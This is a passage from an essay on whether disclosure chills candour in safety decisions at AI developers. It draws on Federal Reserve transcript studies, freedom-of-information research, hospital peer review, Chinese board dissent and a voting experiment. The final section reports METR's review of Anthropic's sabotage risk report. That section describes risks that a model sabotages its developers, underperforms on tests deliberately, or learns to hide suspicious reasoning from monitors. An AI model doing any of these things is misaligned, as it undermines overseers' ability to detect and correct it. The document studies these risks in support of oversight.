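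How much a reviewer loses to legal privilege depends largely on whether the lawyer's work adds a document to the record or replaces one. Merrow's general counsel could write a privileged memo on the legal risks of releasing the model while the test lead's objection, the chair's reply and every draft stayed in the ordinary file. That would be legitimate advice, and a reviewer would lose very little. If the general counsel told the test lead to send her objection only to the legal department, marked as a request for advice, the committee might never have to answer it and no reviewer would know it existed.

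A reviewer can ask the developer for a list of the documents it has withheld as privileged legal advice, with the date, author and recipients of each and whether any of those people was a lawyer. If half of the objections to a release appear on that list, the reviewer should ask whether the test staff who wrote them were seeking legal advice.

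## What happened when the Federal Reserve began publishing its transcripts

Google's staff and GM's engineers kept things out of writing because they expected lawsuits, but nobody can compare what they wrote with what they would have written if they had felt safe. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, accidentally made a similar comparison possible. For more than 15 years, its staff kept transcripts of meetings whose speakers thought no full record would survive, and then the speakers learned that the transcripts existed.

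The transcripts record meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. It has 19 members when every seat is filled: seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks. They normally meet eight times a year. All 19 join the discussion, but only 12 can vote at any one meeting.

### How the members found out

From the mid-1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members knew about the taping but believed staff erased the tapes afterwards. Staff did record over them, but only after typing a nearly word-for-word transcript, and they filed a copy.

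*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) describes how the secret transcripts came to light. In 1993 Congressman Henry B. Gonzalez, angry about the Fed's secrecy and about leaks to the markets, pressed it to become more open. The House Banking Committee held two hearings that autumn. On a conference call on 15 October, while preparing for the second hearing, most FOMC members learned that the transcripts existed.

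Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, was evasive at first and then argued against publication. He told Congress that members tried out half-formed ideas and dropped many of them, and that worrying about publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Under growing pressure, the Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay. It didn't formally extend the policy to future meetings until February 1995, but from November 1993 members could reasonably assume that the public would eventually read whatever they said.

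Economists call this a natural experiment, an event that changes people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. Congress pushed for openness, and nobody was trying to improve the committee's debates. Most members had no warning, so they couldn't have adjusted beforehand. Four had learned about the transcripts earlier in 1993, but if they had already become more careful, a comparison would understate the effect of publication. Many of the same people served before and after, and staff transcribed both periods. The main weakness is that there was no control group whose meetings stayed private, so anything else that changed in late 1993 could be mistaken for an effect of the transcripts.

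### Why watching people could help or hurt

The theory starts from career concerns. A committee member gains if outsiders think she is good at her job, because it may bring her better jobs later or she may like being thought an expert. Publishing transcripts gives outsiders more evidence to judge her by.

It might make her prepare harder, which economists call the discipline effect. In a simplified version of a model by the economist Bengt Holmström, her reward for preparing is proportional to

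h / (k + h)

where k is how much outsiders already know about her ability and h is how much a meeting lets them learn. The fraction is the weight that outsiders put on the new evidence. Suppose that h is 0.25 when the meeting is private, since outsiders see only the minutes and votes, and 1 when they can read the transcript. All these figures are invented.

| | Newcomer (k = 1) | Veteran (k = 9) |
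|---|---|---|
| Private meeting | 20% | 3% |
| Published transcript | 50% | 10% |

Publication raises the newcomer's incentive by 30 points and the veteran's by only 7, because outsiders formed their opinion of the veteran long ago. So if career concerns matter, newcomers should change their behavior more than veterans do.

The other possibility is the conformity effect, in which a member stays closer to the view that outsiders expect from a capable person. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) modelled this in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, and a version with two people shows how it works. Suppose the chair and one member each have a 50 per cent chance of being an expert, and neither knows whether she is one. An expert always judges correctly whether rates should rise, and anyone else is right half the time, so the chair and the member are each right 75 per cent of the time.

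The member and the chair agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 62.5 per cent of the time. The member is an expert and agrees with the chair 37.5 per cent of the time, so outsiders who see them agree raise their estimate of the chance that she is an expert from 50 to 60 per cent. If the two disagree, the estimate falls to 33 per cent. Experts always agree with one another, so disagreement makes both people seem less likely to be experts, whoever was right.

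Now suppose the chair has spoken and the member privately thinks he is wrong. If the meeting is private, objecting does not hurt her reputation with outsiders. If the transcript will be published, objecting lowers her reputation by 27 points. If her objection would raise the chance of a correct decision by 10 points, she will speak only if she cares at least 2.7 times as much about the decision as about her reputation. Outsiders may realise that some members are pretending to agree and give them less credit for it, but even if nearly everyone pretended, objecting would still lower her reputation by 17 points. The loss is also larger when the chair's standing is higher. If outsiders are 90 per cent sure that the chair is an expert, they will be only 9 per cent sure that a member who contradicts him is one, which may be closer to the position of someone who disagreed with Greenspan.

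Andrea Prat, later one of the three economists who studied how FOMC members spoke, showed in 2005 that an employer always gains from seeing the results of an expert's work but can lose from watching the expert do it. An expert who is being watched may ignore what she privately knows and do what people expect of a capable person. Bauke Visser and Otto Swank applied similar reasoning to committees in 2007 and concluded that members have reason to present a united front.

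Secrecy doesn't remove the problem. Swank and his co-authors consider three sceptical members who should change the interest rate only if all three privately favour a change. Outsiders who see only the decision infer from a change that all three agreed. From the 50 per cent starting point, each member's reputation rises to 64 per cent after a change and falls to 46 per cent if the rate stays the same. Members who care enough about reputation will sometimes change the rate even when one of them has good reasons not to.

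Theory alone doesn't settle whether publishing transcripts makes committee members more cautious, more contrary or better prepared. The effect depends on how much they know about their own ability and how much they care about outsiders' opinions. Gilat Levy found in 2007 that members who know they are able may contradict their colleagues more often in public, to show their ability.

### Fewer open disagreements with Greenspan

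*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) examines 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. At these meetings, Chairman Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members gave their views, and those with a vote then voted. Meade had read the transcripts and recorded whether each member agreed with the proposal, wanted a higher rate or wanted a lower one.

After allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts, Meade and Stasavage still found that members were less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan after 1993. In a working paper, Meade and Stasavage (2004) also reported that members became more reluctant to disagree about the "bias", the committee's signal of which way rates might move next.

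Meade and Stasavage could check their explanation against the votes. The Fed had always published these, so the transcripts gave members no new reason to vote differently, and the votes didn't change. Members also became less likely to object in discussion and then vote with Greenspan. In a column about the work, Meade and Stasavage added that off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions were common before 1993, and that members later relied more on prepared statements. They suggested that publication may have allowed Greenspan's views to dominate. They compared Greenspan's fears about publication with those of James Madison, who thought delegates to the 1787 Constitutional Convention would have been more reluctant to give their true opinions in public.

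A newer study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), estimates the size of the change. It counts a member as disagreeing if she recommended a rate at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the chair's. Before publication, governors disagreed 29 per cent of the time. Afterwards, disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points for the average governor and about 4 for the average Reserve Bank president. The data cover 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008, so the result doesn't depend only on the years that Meade and Stasavage chose.

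But a fall in disagreement could mean either that members kept their objections to themselves or that they had fewer to make. Before-and-after comparisons are particularly weak here because members had less to argue about in the mid-1990s economy than in the recession at the start of the decade. Controlling for inflation and growth accounts for some of this difference, but not for anything else that made one period more contentious than the other.

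There were also fairly few open disagreements. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, originally reported that 34 per cent of non-voters and 28 per cent of voters had voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposed rate. After two economists pointed out an error, she corrected the figures to 19.3 and 11.8 per cent and wrote that her main conclusions still stood. The corrected rates amount to about 180 disagreements over nine years, or two or three per meeting.

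Voters dissented formally only 7.5 per cent of the time, so anyone who read just the votes would have missed some of the disagreement even before the transcripts were published. Meade offers several possible reasons for the low rate, including that a member with a small objection may not think it worth a formal dissent, and that some members may have felt they should support a chairman who had to defend the decision to Congress.

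### More preparation and less argument

Hansen, McMahon and Prat looked at everything members said about the economy and interest rates, including when they agreed. They treated two parts of the meeting separately. In the economic discussion, members report on conditions they have spent weeks studying, so discipline should matter most. In the policy discussion, Greenspan spoke first and the others reacted, so they had a clear position to conform to.

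To measure what people talked about, the researchers used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, without being given the topics in advance. They ran it on 26,645 statements from Greenspan's time as chairman and set the number of topics at 40. Each topic was a weighted list of words that a reader would recognise as being about a subject such as inflation, trade or commodity prices. The researchers could then describe each member's contribution to a meeting in percentages, such as 12 per cent inflation and 5 per cent trade.

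The researchers then used Meade's record of who had disagreed with Greenspan to find the topics associated with disagreement. This let them estimate how likely a member was to have agreed with him based on the topics she talked about. They also counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and measured how closely each member's topics matched those of the rest of the committee.

For their main results they compared the four years before the change with the four years after it, using only the 19 members who were serving when it happened. The table shows the average change and how the change varied with members' experience in the Federal Reserve system. The last column is the additional change for a newcomer compared with a colleague who had 20 more years of experience.

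| | Average change after 1993 | Additional change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Economic discussion: words | +10% (weak evidence) | No clear difference |
| Economic discussion: numbers mentioned | +53% | +48% |
| Policy discussion: words | +30% | No clear difference |
| Policy discussion: statements | −16% | −34% |
| Policy discussion: questions | −29% | −52% |
| Policy discussion: numbers mentioned | +45% | +78% |

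Members spoke for longer in the policy discussion, but they asked fewer questions and spoke about one fewer time per meeting, down from an average of just over six. This sounds a lot like the scripted meeting Greenspan had feared. But editing may explain part of the change. After 1993 the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, and removing a few short interjections would have made the discussion look less lively than it was.

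Comparing newcomers with veterans avoids most of this difficulty. An editor, a recession or a new fashion in economics affects everyone at a meeting, so Hansen and colleagues could remove the effects shared by all members at each meeting and examine the differences that remained. They also controlled for each member's usual way of speaking, which matters if some newcomers were unusually talkative or already famous as economists.

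In the economic discussion, newcomers used more data than veterans after the change and covered subjects that their colleagues didn't, as one would expect if they were preparing harder. In the policy discussion, they took part less, kept to a narrower range of topics and were more likely to agree with Greenspan. This last effect was small, about 3 percentage points on an average of roughly 86 per cent.

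As a check, Hansen and his co-authors repeated the analysis on meetings before the real change, pretending it had happened in October 1990. Almost nothing was statistically significant, which is reassuring. However, newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose by 48 per cent after the fake change, the same as after the real one. They attribute this to noise, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule that out. I would still put less weight on the finding about numbers than on the time newcomers spent on data topics, which fell after the fake change and rose by 24 per cent after the real one.

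### Whether newcomers had more influence

Newcomers were therefore bringing more information to the meetings but holding back in the argument over what to do. To judge which effect was larger, Hansen and his co-authors measured whose topics other people took up. They adapted the idea behind PageRank, an algorithm that ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it.

For each pair of members, the researchers compared what one said in the economic discussion with what the other said later in the policy discussion. A member scores higher when colleagues go on to discuss topics similar to hers, especially if those colleagues are influential themselves. The researchers also compared each meeting's policy discussion with the next meeting's, because members often tried to prepare colleagues for a later decision.

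After publication, newcomers' influence rose relative to veterans'. The increase was 2 to 7 per cent within a meeting and 1 to 6 per cent from one meeting to the next, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan at the following meeting rose by 2 to 12 per cent. The researchers concluded that discipline was at least as strong as conformity. In a summary of an earlier version of the study, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2014) partly agreed with Greenspan, writing that publication had made the debate "more sterile" but had brought more information to the meeting.

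This conclusion depends heavily on the influence measure. If a newcomer brings up productivity in March and Greenspan talks about it in May, she may have persuaded him that it mattered, or she may have guessed what he was going to care about and raised it first. The measure would give her the same score in both cases, though anticipating the chairman is closer to conformity than to discipline. The increases were also modest, and some lost statistical significance when the researchers used a shorter period.

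Influence over the topics of a discussion doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, and the researchers acknowledge that their results don't show that US monetary policy improved after 1993. They recommend that central banks try to encourage preparation without conformity, and cite the Bank of England. Its rate-setters debate freely on one day and read out prepared explanations on the next, and in 2015 it committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day. A similar arrangement at Merrow would give reviewers the committee's reasons and the test lead's objection, but not a recording of the argument on 9 March.

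### Why the studies differ

Both studies found that publication made members more reluctant to contradict Greenspan. They differ mainly on what else changed and how much it mattered. Meade and Stasavage measured only disagreement, so their results couldn't show better preparation as a benefit. A newcomer who brought twice as much evidence and agreed with the chairman would have counted only as one fewer dissent.

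Meade and Stasavage measured how much the average member changed, which includes every effect of publication but also the effects of anything else that happened at the same time. Hansen and his co-authors measured how much more newcomers changed than veterans. This removes most of the other causes, but it also misses any effect publication had on everyone equally, such as making all 19 members more cautious to the same degree. When they applied this method to Meade's original record of disagreements, they found that newcomers became less likely to disagree than veterans, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

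Several other things changed in the 1990s. President Clinton appointed governors with more academic backgrounds, including Alan Blinder and Janet Yellen, which could explain some of the additional numbers and technical language. In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a simple formula for setting interest rates, which may have made discussions at every central bank narrower and more technical. The Fed may also have started to care more about presenting a united front to the public, and Greenspan may have become more dominant. Hansen and his co-authors left the new appointees out of their main analysis and found similar results when they included them. Their comparison of newcomers and veterans accounts for the other changes only if they affected both groups equally. A more dominant chairman, for example, might intimidate newcomers more than veterans even if no transcripts were published.

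Iaryczower and his co-authors tried to measure the quality of members' recommendations directly. They built a mathematical model in which each member has private information about the economy, a preference for higher or lower rates, and some concern for reputation. They estimated these factors from members' recommendations before and after 1993, and calculated how often members would have recommended the right policy with and without published transcripts.

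Researchers found that publication made correct recommendations more likely overall, mainly because members hid their personal leanings to look competent and unbiased. It helped in recessions but did some harm in booms. Presidents, who usually wanted higher rates than governors, moved towards lower rates after the change, and governors moved towards higher ones. Some of what members stopped saying may have been prejudice, so the resulting conformity may not have been entirely harmful.

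Less encouragingly, they also found that after publication, but not clearly before it, Reserve Bank presidents' recommendations depended on unemployment in their own regions. The typical president recommended a rate about 0.14 percentage points below the one the committee adopted when regional unemployment was well above the national average, and about 0.14 points above it when regional unemployment was well below. The presidents may have been speaking partly to readers in their own regions. Something similar might happen at AI developers if staff started writing objections to please a particular reviewer.

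Hansen and colleagues judge publication favourably because they think it improved members' preparation. Iaryczower and colleagues also judge it favourably, but they credit the suppression of bias and largely set preparation aside, because members have strong staff to prepare them. Their verdict depends on estimates of things nobody can observe, such as how well informed each member was and which policy was right at the time. I find the evidence that members spoke differently after 1993 much stronger than the evidence that they made better decisions.

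### Whether the argument moved out of the room

All these studies rely on transcripts of formal meetings. If members settled their disagreements elsewhere, the transcripts would show more agreement and less debate even if no one had become more timid.

Swank and his co-authors think publication encourages this. In their model, members who expect to disagree have good reason to meet beforehand, compare views and agree on what to say in public. If all of them attend, the published meeting shows only agreement and outsiders learn nothing about who thought what. If only some attend, the result can be worse than an ordinary private meeting, because those who met earlier arrive with a joint position and may ignore what the others know. The governors could meet beforehand much more easily than the presidents, because the governors all worked in Washington and the presidents were scattered around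 the country.

Swank and colleagues compared these predictions with Meade's data and insiders' accounts, and concluded that part of the debate had probably moved to earlier, informal meetings. Iaryczower and his co-authors found that disagreement fell more among governors than among presidents, which is consistent with this. But they also estimate that the typical governor cares more about reputation than the typical president, which would explain the same pattern without any private meetings.

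Hansen and his co-authors doubt that informal meetings held in advance explain their results. The FOMC voluntarily stays close to the rules of the Sunshine Act, a 1976 law that requires many federal bodies to make decisions in open meetings, and those rules would not allow the whole committee to meet informally beforehand. One-to-one conversations certainly took place. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, wrote that in the week before a meeting Greenspan would visit each governor to explain his views and how he was leaning. But when the researchers dropped the governors from their analysis, the results became stronger, which is hard to explain if private talks among governors were responsible.

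Meyer became a governor after the Federal Reserve began publishing its transcripts, so his account doesn't establish whether Greenspan's visits were a response to that change. Nobody kept transcripts of the visits, so there may be no way to find out how much of the argument moved into them from the recorded meetings.

### How an AI safety committee differs

FOMC members are public officials whose full terms last 14 years for governors and five for Reserve Bank presidents, and the chairman can't simply dismiss them. People on a developer's safety committee usually work for the company whose release they are judging and may own shares in it. At OpenAI, company leaders choose the members of the Safety Advisory Group. Staff in that position may worry more about their employer than about a later reader. If so, outside reviewers could make it easier to speak up, because the employer would know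 that someone else might read the objection and the reply.

The FOMC also meets on a schedule, with a standard agenda and a tape running. Its members could change what they said, but they couldn't avoid being recorded. A release decision at an AI developer takes place partly in drafts, messages and calls, and people choose which of these to use. Merrow's test lead could avoid leaving a record by talking to a colleague in person. The Fed studies can't measure this kind of shift to unrecorded conversation, which may be the larger problem for AI developers.

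The five-year delay probably weakened both effects. A 1994 remark about inflation mattered much less to markets and politicians by the time the public could read it. A reviewer of an AI release would want the papers within weeks, while the company was still selling the model and the people who had objected still worked there. A review system could include a delay, but five years is longer than most models stay in use.

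Fed members also take little personal legal risk when they argue, for example, that a rate rise can wait. A safety researcher who writes that a model has crossed a threshold may find her message in a lawsuit against her employer, and may have to explain it under oath. Concern for reputation fades with experience, but this legal risk doesn't, so veterans might hold back as much as newcomers. That would be a reason to expect more silence at an AI developer than at the Fed.

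The Fed also published its transcripts, with names, for anyone to read, whereas under reviewer-only access a handful of reviewers read the papers in confidence and publish only their conclusions. A clumsy remark would embarrass its author only in front of those reviewers. They would also understand the tests better than most readers of Fed transcripts understand monetary policy, and could tell a well-prepared argument from a merely confident one. In Holmström's model, that ability to judge gives members a reason to prepare, so a few expert readers might produce much of the discipline with less of the conformity.

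## Evidence on candour from governments, hospitals, companies and experiments

Fear of later readers could keep the test lead's objection out of Merrow's file in three ways. She might say nothing, and the committee would vote without hearing her argument. She might argue at the meeting but write nothing down, so that the committee would hear her objection but a later reviewer wouldn't see it. Or she and the chair might settle the matter privately beforehand, and the other three members might never learn of the dispute. People call all three a chilling effect, but silence does far more damage to a decision than an unrecorded conversation. Evidence of one isn't evidence of the others.

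Robert Hazell, who studies government at University College London (UCL), drew similar distinctions when he advised a commission reviewing Britain's Freedom of Information Act. According to the Burns Commission's *Note of meeting between Lord Burns and Professor Hazell, Constitution Unit, UCL* (2015), he separated declines in the thoroughness of officials' advice, the frankness of ministers' discussions, and the quality of the official record. His list omits talk that moves elsewhere, which is the hardest change to study.

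### What British officials wrote down

The Act lets the public ask for government documents. Hazell's group interviewed 100 people about its effect on central government and another 20 for a related project on policymaking. Ministers strongly believed it had made people less candid. Officials had more balanced views, because they knew a request for any particular piece of advice was unlikely. Hazell found no strong evidence that the Act had directly caused a chilling effect. Record-keeping had got worse, but he thought tighter budgets and the move to electronic records were also to blame.

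According to a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley (2012), the group told a parliamentary committee that the quality of advice hadn't suffered, but that written records might sometimes be less full and frank than the advice itself. If so, officials were saying as much as before but writing less of it down, and the loss fell mainly on later readers.

*Evaluating Freedom of Information*, a case study from the REF, Britain's official assessment of university research, lists the chilling effect among several "powerful myths" that UCL's work challenged. Interviews can't support such a strong claim, because an official who had stopped writing frank notes might not admit it, and a minister who disliked the Freedom of Information Act had a reason to exaggerate its harm. Comparing similar files from before and after the Act would give better evidence, though it would still have to separate the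 Act's effect from that of email.

Hazell and Ben Worthy, a politics lecturer, reviewed the Act's first ten years and again found little evidence of chilling, according to a later REF case study. They also argued that a few high-profile cases had distorted people's impression of the law. One was the Information Commissioner's order to release Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war, which was on the minds of some officials Hazell interviewed at the time. Officials may react more to one famous disclosure than to the average risk of disclosure.

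### Protection for officials and doctors

In the United States, the deliberative process privilege lets federal agencies withhold opinions and recommendations that staff wrote before a decision, but generally not the facts or the final reasons. In 2001 the Supreme Court called it an "obvious realization" that officials won't speak candidly if any remark might reach the front page, and it didn't try to measure the effect. Applied to Merrow, the privilege would cover the test lead's objection but not the two test scores.

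Hospital peer review offers a partial test of whether legal protection makes people more willing to speak. A hospital's doctors judge whether a colleague is competent, and the hospital may restrict or end that colleague's right to practise there. In 1986, after hearing that doctors avoided accusing colleagues for fear of lawsuits, Congress gave reviewers limited immunity from damages. Most states added their own immunity, and nearly all keep peer review papers out of court.

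Congress also created a national data bank. Hospitals must report to it any doctor whose privileges they restrict for more than 30 days over competence or conduct. Scheutzow (1999), in *State Medical Peer Review*, graded states by how strongly their laws protected reviewers and compared the number of reports. If protection encouraged doctors to judge one another honestly, states with more of it should have reported more. Benson, Benson and Stein (2016), who want to abolish the protections, say in *Hospital Quality Improvement* that only a strong penalty for failing to report affected the numbers.

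The result is weaker than it looks because every state already had the federal immunity, so Scheutzow could compare only stronger protection with weaker. She also acknowledged that good peer review might catch problems before a hospital needed to discipline anyone, so doctors could have become franker without producing any extra reports. Her comparison does undermine the claim that stronger secrecy leads to more discipline.

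Hospitals everywhere filed few reports. Benson and colleagues draw on *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*, a 2009 report by Levine and Wolfe for the campaign group Public Citizen. Before the data bank opened, officials expected hospitals to file between 5,000 and 10,000 reports a year, but hospitals filed an average of 650 a year from 1990 to 2007. By the end of 2007, 49 per cent of registered hospitals had never filed one.

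Secrecy may also protect people who punish objectors. Benson and colleagues describe doctors who said that hospitals had used peer review against them after they raised safety concerns. They admit that such accounts need to be read with care, since hospitals seldom give their side in detail. As with the dismissals at OpenAI, outsiders can't check who is right.

### Directors whose dissent is public

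In 2004 China's stock market regulator began requiring listed companies to disclose who voted against a board proposal and why. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, used these disclosures from 2004 to 2012 to study directors who had no material business ties to the company. They found 859 proposals on which at least one such director had abstained or voted against, and boards passed 92 per cent of them.

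Jiang and her co-authors mostly compared directors who had voted differently on the same proposal, which controls for differences between companies and between proposals. Directors in their first three-year term were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than colleagues in their second, probably because first-term directors needed management's support to be reappointed, while the rules barred second-term directors from serving a third. Younger and better-known directors dissented more.

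Companies reappointed 44.6 per cent of directors who dissented and 55.6 per cent of their colleagues, and 10.7 per cent of dissenters left before their term ended, against 7.1 per cent of their colleagues. But within three years dissenters had gained an average of 0.15 more seats on other boards than colleagues who had gone along with management. The lower reappointment rate amounts to a loss of about 0.11 of a seat, so in seats alone the gains and losses roughly cancel. Both the early departures and the new seats were concentrated among less well-known directors.

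Another study of Chinese directors, *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, found instead that vigilant directors tended to lose more directorships and got no long-run reward, possibly because companies preferred lax ones. So it remains unclear whether the market for directors rewards those who object.

The regulator seems to have treated dissenters more leniently. When it sanctioned a company, it penalised about 44 per cent of the independent directors, but Jiang and colleagues estimate that dissent cut a director's risk of a penalty to about 31 per cent. The difference disappeared when they compared directors on the same board, which suggests that one person's objection partly protected the others too. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* found that directors became more likely to vote against management after the regulator penalised someone they knew from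 another board for negligence. Legal risk made these directors more outspoken because a recorded objection was their defence. An engineer at an AI developer is in a different position, since a lawsuit would usually target her employer and her objection would help the plaintiff.

This evidence does not show whether disclosure made directors quieter, because the researchers had no record of votes from before 2004. Dissent was rare, at about 0.6 per cent of meetings. Jiang and colleagues cite research on board minutes in Israel, where directors disagreed with the chief executive in about 2 per cent of meetings, but they think China's more consensual culture may explain some of the difference.

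### A committee in the laboratory

An experiment can isolate the effect of being watched. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2016) put 132 students in Zurich into groups of three, each with two voters and an observer. A coin toss had selected a red jar or a blue one, and the voters had to work out which. Each voter had a one-in-four chance of being told the colour for certain. The others got a clue that was right 55 per cent of the time. The voters took a straw poll, chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The group chose blue unless both voted for red.

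The observer then estimated how likely each voter was to be well informed. The voters' pay depended entirely on that estimate, so they earned nothing directly for getting the colour right. Some observers saw only the joint decision, some also saw the individual votes, and others saw the votes, the straw poll and the chat. The table gives the share of wrong decisions, with the prediction from Fehrler and Hughes's model in brackets.

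| What the observer saw | Wrong when the jar was blue | Wrong when the jar was red | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint decision only | 28.3% (25.3%) | 25.8% (25.3%) | 27.0% (25.3%) |
| Decision and votes | 15.5% (25.3%) | 46.1% (25.3%) | 30.8% (25.3%) |
| Decision, votes and talk | 15.8% (11.4%) | 50.7% (56.1%) | 33.3% (33.8%) |

When the observer sees only the joint decision, both voters want to get it right, so they should pool what they know. They go wrong only if both are poorly informed and then choose badly, a probability of 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.45, or 25.3 per cent. If the observer sees everything, a poorly informed voter who changes her mind reveals that she didn't know the answer. Each voter should therefore stick to her own clue, which is right 66 per cent of the time on average. They correctly choose red only if both clues are right, which happens only 44 per cent of the time.

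The students behaved much like this, though less strictly. In the private condition, poorly informed voters always gave way to a partner who claimed to know the answer and disagreed with them. With the observer watching everything, they gave way less than half the time. Observation also made voters say less about how well informed they were and overstate it more often. In private, almost nobody falsely claimed to be well informed. Under full observation, only half the voters mentioned how well informed they were, and 51 per cent of those who claimed to be well informed were lying.

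The effect of observation on decisions depended on the default. If a developer holds a model back by default and the committee must agree unanimously to release it, a watched committee would make fewer dangerous releases but cause more needless delays. If release is the default and the committee must agree to stop it, observation would make dangerous releases more common and needless delays less common. Merrow decided by majority vote, but its situation was probably closer to the second case because a customer was waiting and a launch date was set.

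### Moving the talk elsewhere

Some observers saw the individual votes but not the discussion, like people reading the voting record of a committee that meets privately. Voters in these groups had an error rate closer to that under full observation, though Fehrler and Hughes had expected them to do as well as voters in full privacy. The main reason was that some well-informed voters hid what they knew. In the straw poll, 19 per cent of them lied about the colour and another 5 per cent stayed silent, probably to stand out from a partner who then voted wrongly. No well-informed voters lied or stayed silent when the observer saw only the joint decision. Keeping the discussion private didn't restore candour while people still expected someone to judge their individual votes.

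The experiment assigned people to these conditions, so it can't show how often real committees would choose to meet privately. Economists who studied the Federal Reserve's transcripts couldn't measure this either. Hospitals provide some direct evidence. Benson and colleagues describe a 1994 study of 144 rural hospitals in the Pacific Northwest, in which about a fifth had made more use of measures that avoided a report to the data bank. These hospitals monitored a doctor without restricting his work, sent him on a course, let him resign, or suspended him for less than 31 days. Some of these measures may have been sensible responses to minor problems, but none would appear in the national record.

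In a similar example in the Burns Commission note, Hazell said that people in countries that exempt all Cabinet papers from disclosure sometimes attached information to those papers to make it exempt. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary email works the same way. General Motors' missing minutes are also a warning, but people there expected lawsuits rather than a confidential review, so they may have had more to fear.

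### Engineers with shares in the company

The British evidence is the most reassuring, but it applies poorly to a file like Merrow's. Officials stayed fairly calm because they thought nobody would ask for most of what they wrote. A reviewer with access to Merrow's file would certainly read the test lead's page, and on a committee of five, removing the names wouldn't hide who wrote it.

Staff who own shares have a stake that neither the students nor the Chinese directors had. The directors earned about $6,840 a year from the post on average and weren't significant shareholders, so they lost little when share prices fell by 2 to 2.6 per cent around the announcement of a dissent. A safety engineer with $2 million of her employer's shares would lose $52,000 if the price fell by 2.6 per cent after news of her objection. Reviewer-only access would mostly remove this risk by keeping the objection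 out of the news, but she could still lose money if the objection delayed a profitable release. Her shares also give her a reason to prevent an accident that could ruin the company, though a delay is immediate and certain while an accident may never happen.

Many employees receive their shares in stages and may lose the rest if they leave. Like the first-term directors, they depend on management for something they don't yet have, so they may be less willing to object than colleagues who already own their shares. Well-known researchers may speak more freely, as the better-known directors did, because they could probably find work elsewhere. A safety committee staffed with recent recruits would therefore be made up of the employees with the most to lose by objecting.

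The experiment is harder to apply. Its observer decided what the voters earned, so she resembles a manager more than an outside reviewer. Merrow's managers can already read the committee's minutes and see how each member voted, so the test lead is almost fully observed before any reviewer arrives. Much of the damage that Fehrler and Hughes measured may already have happened. A reviewer would add to that damage mainly if the test lead expected the reviewer's conclusions to affect her pay or her next job.

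## What outside reviewers of AI developers have been shown so far

Some outsiders have read internal papers at AI developers. Most of them work for METR, the evaluation group that criticised Anthropic's staff survey, and METR usually publishes a list of what it received. On its *Featured Research* page, METR writes that it takes no payment for this work, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Its money comes from elsewhere, and on its *Updates* page it reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR can't review anything unless a developer gives it access, and this affects the terms it accepts.

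### Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report

In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft of its report on whether Claude Opus 4 might work against its developers or users. The draft marked the passages that Anthropic planned to cut from the public version. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel, but at first couldn't discuss the material with the rest of METR.

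METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the other documents Anthropic shared: the draft critique by its internal stress-testing team, samples of data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to rule that Opus 4 was below a threshold for dangerous autonomy. The evidence for the ruling is especially useful because Anthropic gathered it to make a decision, not to persuade a reviewer. METR could check whether the ruling was reasonable, but it doesn't mention minutes or votes, so it probably couldn't check whether anyone at Anthropic had argued against the ruling.

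METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the sabotage report or the documents behind it. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of breaches of its policy related to sabotage. An ordinary objection like the one from Merrow's test lead wouldn't count as such a report, so METR could learn little from the answer about how much staff disagreed.

### The assurance checklist

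Early in the review, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of ten assumptions about the model to confirm, with a short explanation for each. It had used a similar list with OpenAI for GPT-5. The checklist covers facts that only the developer can know. For example, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it hadn't trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability, that staff had never seen the model deliberately do badly on a test, and that METR had all the information researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be.

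With the last of these, a reviewer could have asked about missing information on the biology threshold, and Merrow would then have had to mention the score of 67 or give a false answer in writing. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the completed checklist, which would give anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object.

METR then wanted to compare the answers with what staff believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and allowed METR to arrange private interviews with them and with other employees. METR wanted to speak to people who hadn't seen the company's answers. It had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview can't confirm much.

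METR achieved more with its follow-up questions. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic monitors that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to stop writing it down while behaving as before. Anthropic first said it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the sabotage report.

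Anthropic's wrong answer on the checklist was probably an honest mistake, since Anthropic itself found the evidence against it. But a reviewer who had accepted the checklist without further questions would have relied on a wrong statement about an important point. METR's main disagreement with the report was that Opus 4 might be reasoning towards bad ends without the tests showing it.

The checklist would not have helped much with questions about the release decision, because all ten of its assumptions concern the model rather than who approved the release or who objected. METR also couldn't publish Anthropic's answers, or even reveal which assumptions the company had confirmed.

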